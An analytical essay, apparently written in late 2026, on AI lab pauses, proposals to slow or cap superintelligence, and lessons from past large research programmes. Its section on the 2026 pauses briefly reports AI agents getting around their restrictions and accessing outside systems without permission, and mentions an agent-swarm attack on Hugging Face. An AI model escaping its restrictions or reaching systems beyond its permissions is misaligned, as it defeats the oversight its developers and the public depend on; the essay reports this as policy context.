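The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. One reason they give is that many leading AI companies say they aim to build it within a decade. This is unusually direct evidence that declaring such a goal can provoke demands for limits.

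The demand has since reached Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. That should improve the bill's chances, though Trump could veto it.

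In July 2026 an open letter from inside the industry, "Pacing the Frontier", called for slower AI development. Siegler attributes the campaign to some of the leading laboratories, "or at least some employees at those labs". Two months later Amodei used the phrase for the title of an essay.

Employees have influence that outside campaigners lack, because laboratories can't easily replace them. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

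### The pauses of August and September 2026

The pauses followed incidents in which AI agents, during training or testing, got around their restrictions and accessed outside systems without permission. OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI began training the model behind its autumn mathematics results the same day, so the delayed run may well have produced that model.

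Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI went further and paused most training and evaluation of its most capable models, promising to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It later said the pause had put it at a real disadvantage against its competitors.

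OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its successor, GPT-6.2, was on ARC Prize's results list by 17 November, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer for a better Astra. thezvi found the newer model more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

Neither company stopped releasing products. The day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Altman introduced a line of always-on agents called Dots and an upgrade to a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026).

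Siegler lists some cynical explanations for the summer's pauses. The leaders may have wanted to keep others from catching up, to slow their spending before selling shares, or simply to cope with a shortage of chips. If chips were the problem, the pauses delayed general AI by less than their full length, because a company short of chips can use the ones a pause frees for other research.

### Amodei's plan for a speed limit

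Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes even "an extra year or two", well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

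His September plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

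Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait that exempts safety research, and Amodei says it may lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Unlike the earlier pauses, this one was not prompted by an incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the delay but by no means all.

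Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates. It still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to start pretraining.

A wait of fourteen days per generation is very short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total only 84 days.

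The true loss is smaller at today's pace, because researchers keep using the previous model while they wait. If a new model makes research r times as fast as its predecessor did, a wait of w days loses

w × (1 − 1/r)

days of work at the new speed. For a model that is 1.2 times as fast, a 14-day wait loses about two days and a 90-day wait loses 15. With four such models a year, the loss comes to nine days a year under Anthropic's rule and two months under the strictest version of the proposed law.

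A mandatory waiting period matters more if AI ever starts building its successors within days. If each model must wait 90 days before it can help build the next, there can be only about four generations a year, however fast the models work, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait. Such a rule would slow an intelligence explosion far more than it slows today's research. Most of the delay falls on superintelligence if general AI arrives before the explosion, but the rule delays both if general AI itself depends on many rapid generations of self-improvement.

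### Whether a limit on superintelligence spares general AI

Under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to strengthen their internal controls, to have an independent auditor assess them, and to set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. None of these terms restricts how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build it. Amodei says the accord also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since let evaluators in, though thezvi complains that they don't get the full access of an employee.

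OpenAI's reply to Amodei, *People must remain in control of the future*, comes closer to exempting general AI from restrictions. In it, Altman and Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could loosen the limit as they became more confident in their safety methods. A limit set above human level would seem to leave room for general AI.

A limit on superintelligence might not work as intended, because AI's abilities are uneven. A model that proves famous theorems but can't reliably finish a day's research exceeds the limit in one respect and is well below human level in another. If a regulator judged the model by its best ability, the company might have to stop before the weaker ones caught up. Judging it by its weakest ability would leave the company unrestricted until general AI existed.

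OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for thresholds. A model with a perplexity of ten is roughly as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses much of what models gain from reasoning step by step. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) points out that OpenAI took its figures from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and that the proposal doesn't mention government intervention.

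Which activities a rule covers matters as much as the limit it sets. A rule about releasing models would barely affect a straight-shot laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence Inc. Amodei wants risk assessments before each training run and before any internal use of a model, which would cover such a laboratory too.

### Limits on combinations and limits on compute

Aguirre wants to stop general AI as well as superintelligence. If a system combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, he would make its developers strictly liable for harm, meaning liable even if they had taken care. Systems that lack one of the three could qualify for protection from that liability. A driverless taxi is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but not autonomous, so both would face lighter rules. He would also cap the compute used to train and run AI.

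Under the part of his plan that deals with combinations, a company could keep building AI that does almost any intellectual task under supervision, so the plan would cause little or no delay to general AI on the weaker definition. The stronger definition requires AI that can work alone across all fields, which he wants to prevent, so that delay would last until governments changed their minds.

A cap on training compute alone could stop a very large medical model that poses little danger while allowing a smaller general agent that a company has trained more cleverly. OpenAI kept improving a single base model for 18 months through post-training, which a cap on pretraining alone would not have restricted.

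Such a cap also weakens over time. If general AI needs ten times the permitted compute today and better methods halve that requirement every year, general AI will fit under the cap after 3.3 years. If they halve it every six months, that will take about 20 months. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to stop general AI. Even then, a laboratory could run thousands of copies of a permitted model, so Aguirre has good reason to limit operation as well as training.

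Governments can check a compute cap more easily than a limit on autonomy. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, whereas autonomy depends partly on how somebody uses a model. A customer can turn a supervised assistant into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly prompts it to continue. Aguirre's combination of the two limits therefore seems sensible if the purpose is to stop general AI.

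### The arguments against slowing down

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the nonprofit's researchers propose a verified slowdown by the United States and China, with companies in several countries scaling up slowly and publishing everything except their models' weights. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

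Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that safe AI is possible, and that its benefits are too great to give up. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, every year of delay, including a year spent on his own plan, would mean deaths that AI could have prevented. thezvi thinks America's lead over China is large enough to make the concern about authoritarian states fairly weak, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

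Other opponents distrust whoever would enforce the limits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out newcomers. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, similarly sees Amodei's first essay as an attempt to exclude China from governing AI.

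These objections are mostly reasons to expect that governments won't agree to a slowdown, or to think that the delay wouldn't be worthwhile. They don't show that a slowdown would fail to delay general AI. The more serious practical difficulty is that others may carry on. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

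### Weeks so far, years on paper

| Brake | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in deployment-focused training, August 2026 | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier training, August 2026 | Several weeks |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining, November 2026 to January 2027 | At least six weeks |
| Amodei's hope for a coordinated slowdown | One or two years |
| AI Futures Project's plan for superintelligence | Until 2040 |

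A pause delays general AI only until somebody else builds it. If the leader stops for p months and the next developer is g months behind, the delay is the smaller of p and g. According to Amodei, the gap between the leading American laboratories rarely exceeds a few months, and Chinese models rarely trail them by more than six months to a year. One company alone can therefore delay general AI by a few months at most, and all the American companies together by about a year. The maximum delay is slightly longer if the followers depend on copying the leader.

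By this reasoning, Amodei's delay of one or two years would probably require China to slow down too, or export controls to hold it back further. A delay until 2040 would certainly require China to slow down. The pauses of 2026 may not have changed when general AI arrives, since Google kept going and OpenAI was soon releasing frontier models again. The ten months in the racing example would outweigh every pause so far, but that figure depends on invented assumptions.

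The pauses of August and September would probably also have happened in much the same way without the aim of superintelligence. A company that wanted only to sell programming agents would still have trained them to work for hours without supervision, and would have had to stop and repair them when they misbehaved.

Anthropic's six-week delay owes more to the pursuit of superintelligence, because Amodei worries about AI that builds its own successor. But companies were serving customers when they developed many of the coding skills involved. The pursuit of superintelligence is most strongly linked to proposals that nobody has yet enacted. The *Statement on Superintelligence* and the Sanders–Casar bill both single out superintelligence, and the statement's signatories drew their argument from the companies' own announcements. If Congress passed the bill, the pursuit of superintelligence could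 delay general AI far longer than any pause has, unless the law left enough room for AI that merely matches people.

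## What earlier ambitious research programmes show

Governments have several times committed large sums to a single scientific goal. The results range from an atomic bomb, built in about three and a half years, to a computer simulation of the whole human brain, still incomplete after ten. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) offers one way to explain such differences. It argues that a massive push can greatly speed up a technology once researchers have worked out the basic science and know which problems remain, but that extra money helps little before then.

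Levin and Maas's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1932 the US government could have devoted 40% of the country's GDP to military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had divided the work into parts, such as enriching uranium and making explosive lenses, that different teams could work on at the same time. Levin and Maas say that such a problem has a large "surface area". A problem with a small surface area depends on a few breakthroughs that have to come in order, and hiring a thousand more people would do little to speed up the first.

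They call the period when a push would work the "runway". In 2020 they thought general AI would probably have a runway but that the field had not reached it yet. They also thought the field might already be on it, if enlarging existing models was enough, or that there might never be one, if a single idea that was cheap to implement suddenly turned existing technology into general AI.

The timing of a push matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that general AI needs six more years of basic research, which money can't speed up, and then ten years of engineering, which a huge budget could cut to four. If the push starts when the basic research is finished, general AI arrives in 10 years instead of 16. A push that starts today and collapses after four years achieves nothing, and if it also discredits the field and halves the speed of basic research, the remaining two years of research take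 four. General AI then arrives two years later than it would have without the push.

### Which signs of a runway AI shows in 2026

Levin and Maas list six signs that a field is close to the runway. They admit that the signs are vague, because making them exact would require already knowing how close general AI is.

| Sign | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers can list sub-problems that together would produce general AI | Several known gaps, but no agreed list |
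| They can predict what more data, training time or compute will achieve | Roughly, for benchmark scores |
| Progress depends on capital more than on rare discoveries | Largely, at the biggest laboratories |
| Several approaches can go ahead in parallel | Many experiments, but few rival methods at full scale |
| Tests give quick results | Yes for code and mathematics, no for most other work |
| Well-informed companies and governments act as if the runway has begun | Companies do, governments only partly |

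The last sign has changed the most. In 2020 Levin and Maas noted that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, and took this as evidence that nobody saw a runway. They estimated that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year, 0.4% of American GDP at the time, and thought this was effectively beyond the means of private companies. Anthropic's existing commitments to buy compute average about $105 billion a year until the end of 2030.

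That is strong evidence of what Anthropic and its backers believe, but the figure also reflects demand for today's models, since some of those chips will serve customers. Investors can also be wrong about a runway, as Levin and Maas acknowledge.

The evidence for the first sign is much weaker. Chollet, LeCun and Sutskever have each named a different missing piece, and the laboratories define general AI differently. More funding may close the main gaps within a few years if they are memory and reliability, but if the main gap is the poor generalisation that worries Sutskever, the field still lacks some of its basic science.

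AI in 2026 seems to be heading towards superhuman work in fields where a computer can check the answers, because feedback there is fast and more compute reliably helps. It isn't clear that this progress will lead to general AI.

### The bomb and the genome

Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, but by the time the Manhattan Project began in 1942, they understood it well enough to plan a weapon. The project cost about $2 billion in the dollars of the time, and its spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP. It tested a bomb in July 1945.

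The Manhattan Project also pursued several routes at once, and with only one it could have lost years. Its engineers enriched uranium by more than one method and made a second bomb material, plutonium. In 1944 physicists found that plutonium wouldn't work in the simplest design, which fires one piece into another, so the Los Alamos laboratory reorganised itself around a design that squeezes the metal with explosives.

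The Manhattan Project's by-products included nuclear reactors and radioactive isotopes for medicine. Many physicists left universities for war work, but governments funded physics far more generously after the war than before it.

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. It ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $5.2 billion in 2020 dollars, or $400 million a year. Frederick Sanger had published a practical way of reading DNA in 1977, so the remaining task was to do it faster, more cheaply and on an enormous scale. Laboratories could divide the chromosomes among themselves. They finished two years early, although other researchers did not complete the last 8% or so of the sequence until 2022.

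Many biologists at first opposed the Human Genome Project, partly because they feared it would take money from smaller grants. *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) explains that the genome project is a poor precedent for every large project that meets early criticism, because its goals were well defined and its challenges were mostly technological and well posed.

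The Human Genome Project made DNA sequencing so much cheaper that ordinary laboratories now use it routinely, which probably made up for any grants that other biology research lost to it. But the cures that some supporters had promised came much more slowly than the sequence, because researchers could plan when to finish reading the DNA but not when they would discover what all of it does.

### The war on cancer

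In January 1971 President Nixon called for an effort against cancer like the ones that had split the atom and taken people to the moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. Campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary. The National Cancer Institute's annual budget rose from $233 million in 1971 to $815 million in 1977, more than doubling after inflation.

Biologists didn't yet know enough about cancer. Nobody had identified a human gene that drives it, and "cancer" turned out to be many diseases with different causes. Nobody found a general cure by 1976, and nobody has since. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

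The campaign did produce knowledge by expanding research on viruses that cause cancer in animals. In 1976, work on one of these viruses showed that it had picked up its cancer gene from normal cells, which changed how biologists understood cancer. Virologists trained in this research later helped identify HIV.

Many biologists had feared that a separate cancer agency would drain money from other medical research, and Congress kept the institute inside the National Institutes of Health. Missing the deadline did not cause funding to collapse either. Voters still wanted a cure, and doctors were making progress against a few cancers, such as childhood leukaemia. So a premature push doesn't always lead to the backlash in the invented example above.

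### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project from 1982 to 1992. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that it cost ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and employed around 100 young engineers. They set out to build computers that would use many processors at once to draw logical inferences. Programs would be written as statements in logic instead of step-by-step instructions.

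Logic programming was only about ten years old when the project began. Researchers could write small programs with it, but nobody had shown that a computer could use it to reason usefully about everyday knowledge, however many processors the computer had.

The FGCS engineers built working inference machines, but whether the project met its goal depends on which goal one means. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel thought the public had mistaken a broad vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. He put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero" and would have had to call it a total failure by that measure. He judged it instead as basic research, and praised it for showing that logic could serve as one framework for both machines and software and that parallel processing brought enormous gains.

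Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, go further and argue that making Japanese industry more competitive was never the goal. This seems too generous. Early descriptions of the project promised original research for the whole world, but they also promised integrated systems suitable for the main computer applications of the next decade. The project delivered much more of the research than of the systems.

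Bibel expected the economic impact to be enormous in the long run. More than 30 years later, logic programming is still a specialised tool. Today's AI runs on highly parallel chips, but these chips do arithmetic for neural networks, and their designers drew mainly on computer graphics rather than on the Japanese machines.

The project had a much larger effect abroad. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* says that Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, led a very successful campaign to present the project as a major economic threat to the United States. He called for a national programme comparable to the space shuttle. Britain launched the Alvey programme, Europe launched ESPRIT, and American companies formed a research consortium with government backing.

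The American programme that followed the Japanese one cost more than twice as much. This is better evidence than anything available about today's laboratories that an announced aim can make rivals spend more.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

That American programme was the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began it in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years to advance "machine intelligence". *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of the standard history of the programme, lists three military applications: an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. DARPA also paid for new chips and computer designs.

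DARPA chose those applications partly to win over its funders. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing research, thought technical progress was too uncertain for anyone to promise particular machines. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, agreed but was willing to name applications anyway. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes much of Cooper's success in selling the programme in Washington to that willingness.

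DARPA based the programme on the belief that existing methods for computer vision, language understanding and expert systems were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware. Expert systems consist of rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists. They can work well on a narrow task, such as choosing the parts for a computer order, but they don't learn and have no general knowledge.

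Speech recognition progressed well, but other projects disappointed. DARPA abandoned the robotic vehicle at the end of 1987. Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) concludes that the agency's leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to high-performance numerical computing.

Levin and Maas call the programme a failed attempt at what people would now call general AI, and think DARPA wrongly judged that the research was far enough along for a large project to achieve it. They seem right, though the aim was narrower than they suggest. DARPA wanted computers that could support human intelligence and sometimes act alone, which a few good military systems could have achieved without general intelligence.

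The programme had useful by-products, such as Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, which it funded and which laid an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen wonders what would have happened if DARPA's billion dollars had gone to computer networks instead. Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web at the time with almost no financial support. The web later supplied much of the text from which language models learn, so Bowen's alternative might have done more for AI than the AI programme did. But nobody in 1983 could have chosen it for that reason, and Berners-Lee did not need DARPA's money to develop the web.

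### How much of the AI winter the programmes caused

Funding and enthusiasm for AI fell sharply in the late 1980s and stayed low for about two decades, a period called the AI winter. At a conference in 1984, Yale professor Drew McDermott had described a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapsed within five years, the Fifth Generation project made no progress, every start-up failed, and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He called this scenario unlikely, but much of it happened.

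The failure of the Fifth Generation project can't have started the slump, because the project was still running in 1992, several years after the slump began. Strategic Computing fits the dates better, since DARPA gave up the vehicle in 1987. But Communications of the ACM also lists the Reagan-era budget cuts and the collapse of the expert systems market as causes.

That collapse came from the cost of maintaining expert systems, which customers would have discovered even if DARPA's vehicle had driven perfectly. Companies bought the systems to replace scarce specialists, then had to hire new specialists to maintain them. By 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems, the industry's most famous success. Few companies could afford that, particularly since a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

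However, the government programmes also affected the market. Fear of Japan brought in public money and publicity, which helped sell expert systems to companies that couldn't use them. The programmes probably contributed more to the AI winter by inflating the boom than by missing their targets. Nobody has measured how much of the lost funding was due to each cause.

The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Most of the money DARPA withdrew had come from Strategic Computing. Suppose AI research would have received 100 units of money a year without a boom, but a boom raises this to 200 for five years and a slump then lowers it to 70. The boom adds 500 units in total and the slump removes 30 a year, so the field loses money overall only if the slump lasts more than about 17 years. The real figures aren't known, but measuring the loss from the peak exaggerates the harm if the same programmes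 created the peak.

The winter was not worldwide either. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Many accounts describe an earlier AI winter, from 1974 to 1980, and blame it on a critical report that James Lighthill wrote for a British research council in 1973. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* disputes this. Membership of the main American special-interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. The council had commissioned Lighthill to justify ending its support for one laboratory, in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress barred DARPA from funding research without direct military relevance because of concerns about the Pentagon's influence on universities, not because AI had failed to deliver.

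Membership figures don't measure funding, and the few laboratories that depended on DARPA may well have suffered even as the field grew. Still, broken promises seem to explain less of AI's troubles in the 1970s than people usually claim. The clearest case of disappointment leading directly to a loss of funding is machine translation, where government money dried up after an American scientific panel issued a damning verdict in 1966.

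The later winter's effect on general AI is harder to judge than its effect on budgets. Most of the money in the boom went to programs based on rules and logic, and the major textbooks of the time ignored neural networks or dismissed them in a few lines. Researchers developed what became deep learning under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". According to a later article in the same series, listed in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, AI became more varied in these years because the loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ideas.

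If so, the winter delayed general AI less than one would expect from the fall in spending, and may even have helped. Neural networks also needed faster chips and more data, which AI budgets could not have bought in 1990. But the researchers who kept working on them had little money, and with more they might have made some of their discoveries of the 2000s sooner.

### The Human Brain Project

Europe's Human Brain Project resembles the direct pursuit of superintelligence in that its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, skipped intermediate goals and promised the final one. He said the project would reconstruct and simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within a decade. The formal proposal was more cautious, with plans to build computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately" emulate the brain's computational abilities.

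The Human Brain Project began in October 2013. Markram had been working since 2005 on simulating a rat's neocortical column, a unit of about 100,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has around 86 billion. Frégnac and Laurent pointed out that nobody had a detailed map of the connections between neurons, that laboratories recorded their data in incompatible formats, and that there were no biological hypotheses for the simulation to test. In Levin and Maas's terms, the problem had a small surface area.

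The European Commission chose the project in a competition and promised €1 billion, but researchers would have to raise about half of that from other sources. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project eventually received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

In 2014 the Human Brain Project's three leaders moved its plan further towards computing. They cut the part on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces thought and behaviour, and 18 laboratories left. On 7 July, neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They complained of an overly narrow approach and poor governance, and asked for an independent review. If the review did not fix these problems, they wanted the money to go to grants for individual researchers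 studying the brain. They also threatened to boycott the projects meant to bring in the other half of the budget. More than 750 people had signed the message by September.

A mediation committee of 27 scientists examined the dispute, and all but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. The World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) quotes their finding that the project was "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain". The committee recommended setting fewer, more concrete objectives, funding outside researchers, and bringing back cognitive neuroscience. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) adds that the committee wanted the simulation broken down into smaller, better-defined computing problems. The board replaced the three leaders with a larger committee, and the project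 changed direction.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the experts who evaluated it for the European Commission describe it very favourably. They report that it produced more than 3,000 publications, 12 new companies and a detailed atlas of the brain. EBRAINS, the project's online collection of data and software, had users at about 1,500 institutions.

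The project had also built computer models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. A trial of these models recruited 356 people in France.

Pipa and colleagues note that the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. These are reasonable targets for a software platform, but a project can meet them without learning how the brain works. Yves Frégnac, who stayed in the project despite his criticisms, told Scientific American that he could see "bits of the brain" in its results but not the brain. Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the open letter, had expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough and didn't think it had.

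### Whether the project took money from other neuroscience

Frégnac and Laurent report that many scientists feared the Human Brain Project would take money from basic research. The project's €406 million in EU funding could have paid for about 34 projects at €12 million each, the most that the same EU programme had previously given to a project combining neuroscience and computing. On this comparison, Europe gave up a lot of varied research to fund one plan.

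But without the Human Brain Project, the money wouldn't necessarily have gone to neuroscience. It came from a programme for future technologies, and the project had beaten proposals on other subjects. If the Commission had rejected the project, one of the four runners-up would probably have received the money. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubts that it would have got funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the unrealistic goal brought brain research money it would not otherwise have had.

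The harm to other researchers is easier to see inside the project. The 18 laboratories had planned their work around the project and then lost their place in it, and the dispute took up much of the project's first 18 months. Pipa and colleagues think the early quarrels still divide the field. Money that national funding bodies set aside for partner projects is also more likely to have come out of ordinary research budgets.

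The Human Brain Project may have increased spending elsewhere, as the Fifth Generation project did. Frégnac and Laurent wrote that the impression of a huge European investment had spurred the United States and China to start well-funded brain programmes. President Obama announced the American programme in April 2013, three months after the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project. The timing fits their account, but three months is a short time to plan a national programme, so the Americans had probably already started.

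A secretive straight-shot laboratory that missed its goal would leave other researchers less to use than these programmes did. Other scientists can use the brain atlas because the project published it, and DARPA's university teams and the Japanese engineers also shared much of their work.

### The six programmes compared

| Programme | Goal | Dates and cost | Remaining problems clear at the start? | Goal met? | Main by-products |
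|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Atomic bomb | 1942–1945, about $2 billion | Mostly | Yes | Reactors, medical isotopes |
| Human Genome Project | Sequence of human DNA | 1990–2003, about $5.2 billion in 2020 dollars | Yes | Yes, with gaps | Cheap sequencing |
| War on cancer | Cure for cancer | From 1971, $815 million a year by 1977 | No | No | Understanding of cancer genes |
| Fifth Generation | Computers that reason with knowledge | 1982–1992, $417 million | No | Partly | Logic programming, parallel machines |
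| Strategic Computing | Machine intelligence for military use | 1983–1993, about $1 billion | No | Mostly not | Speech recognition, Navlab |
| Human Brain Project | Simulation of the human brain | 2013–2023, €607 million | No | No | Brain atlas, EBRAINS |

The pattern fits Levin and Maas's argument. The two programmes whose remaining problems were clear at the start met their goals, and the other four missed theirs or met them only in part. If clarity at the start had nothing to do with success, a match this close would occur by chance only one time in 15.

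The table doesn't support the idea that an ambitious but premature aim ruins the research around it. Cancer research kept its funding, and European neuroscience gained new tools but also had a bitter dispute. Only AI had a long slump, and a failed market caused much of it.

### Why six cases prove little

The one-in-15 figure wrongly assumes both that somebody picked the programmes at random and that they judged how clear the problems were without knowing how the programmes ended. These programmes are famous because they succeeded or failed spectacularly, and it is easy to call a problem well posed once somebody has solved it.

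Levin and Maas's examples are even more selective. They think large-scale engineering will likely achieve general AI because it succeeded in the projects they consider most comparable: the atomic bomb, the moon landings, the Human Genome Project, and two large physics instruments. They mention Strategic Computing only in a footnote and don't mention the war on cancer.

Judgements made at the time are better evidence. McDermott's 1984 warning about AI and the criticisms of the Human Brain Project written in its first year were largely right. But the biologists who opposed the genome project early on were largely wrong, so expert doubts don't reliably identify a premature programme.

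The successes also had more money. The Human Brain Project spent about €61 million a year and the Fifth Generation project about $42 million, compared with $400 million a year for the genome project. Perhaps the brain and AI programmes failed partly because they had too little money. The war on cancer counts against this explanation, since the National Cancer Institute's 1977 budget was about $3.5 billion in 2020 dollars, nearly nine times what the genome project spent in a year. But that is a single case, and cancer may be a harder problem.

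None of the six programmes has a comparison case, because nobody can rerun the 1980s without the Fifth Generation project or give the brain project's money to 34 smaller teams instead. Estimates of how much each programme set back other research, including the estimates here, are therefore guesses about what would have happened without it.

Governments ran all six programmes, so a minister or an agency director could end them. Today, customers pay for much of the work at several AI companies, and a government could not stop that revenue by cancelling a grant. But the expert-systems firms of the 1980s also had customers, and lost them within a few years.

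Research automation may matter more, though no earlier programme offers any evidence about it. A half-finished general AI can already write code and run experiments, so it can help researchers finish it in a way that a half-finished bomb could not. If AI also learns to come up with the missing ideas, money spent on chips will buy basic research as well as engineering, and Levin and Maas's distinction between the two will matter much less.

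General AI is also a much vaguer goal than a bomb or a DNA sequence. Everyone at the test site in July 1945 could see that the bomb worked, and biologists can check a sequence letter by letter. The Fifth Generation project's goal was vaguer too, and its evaluators still disagreed about what that goal had been after the money was spent.
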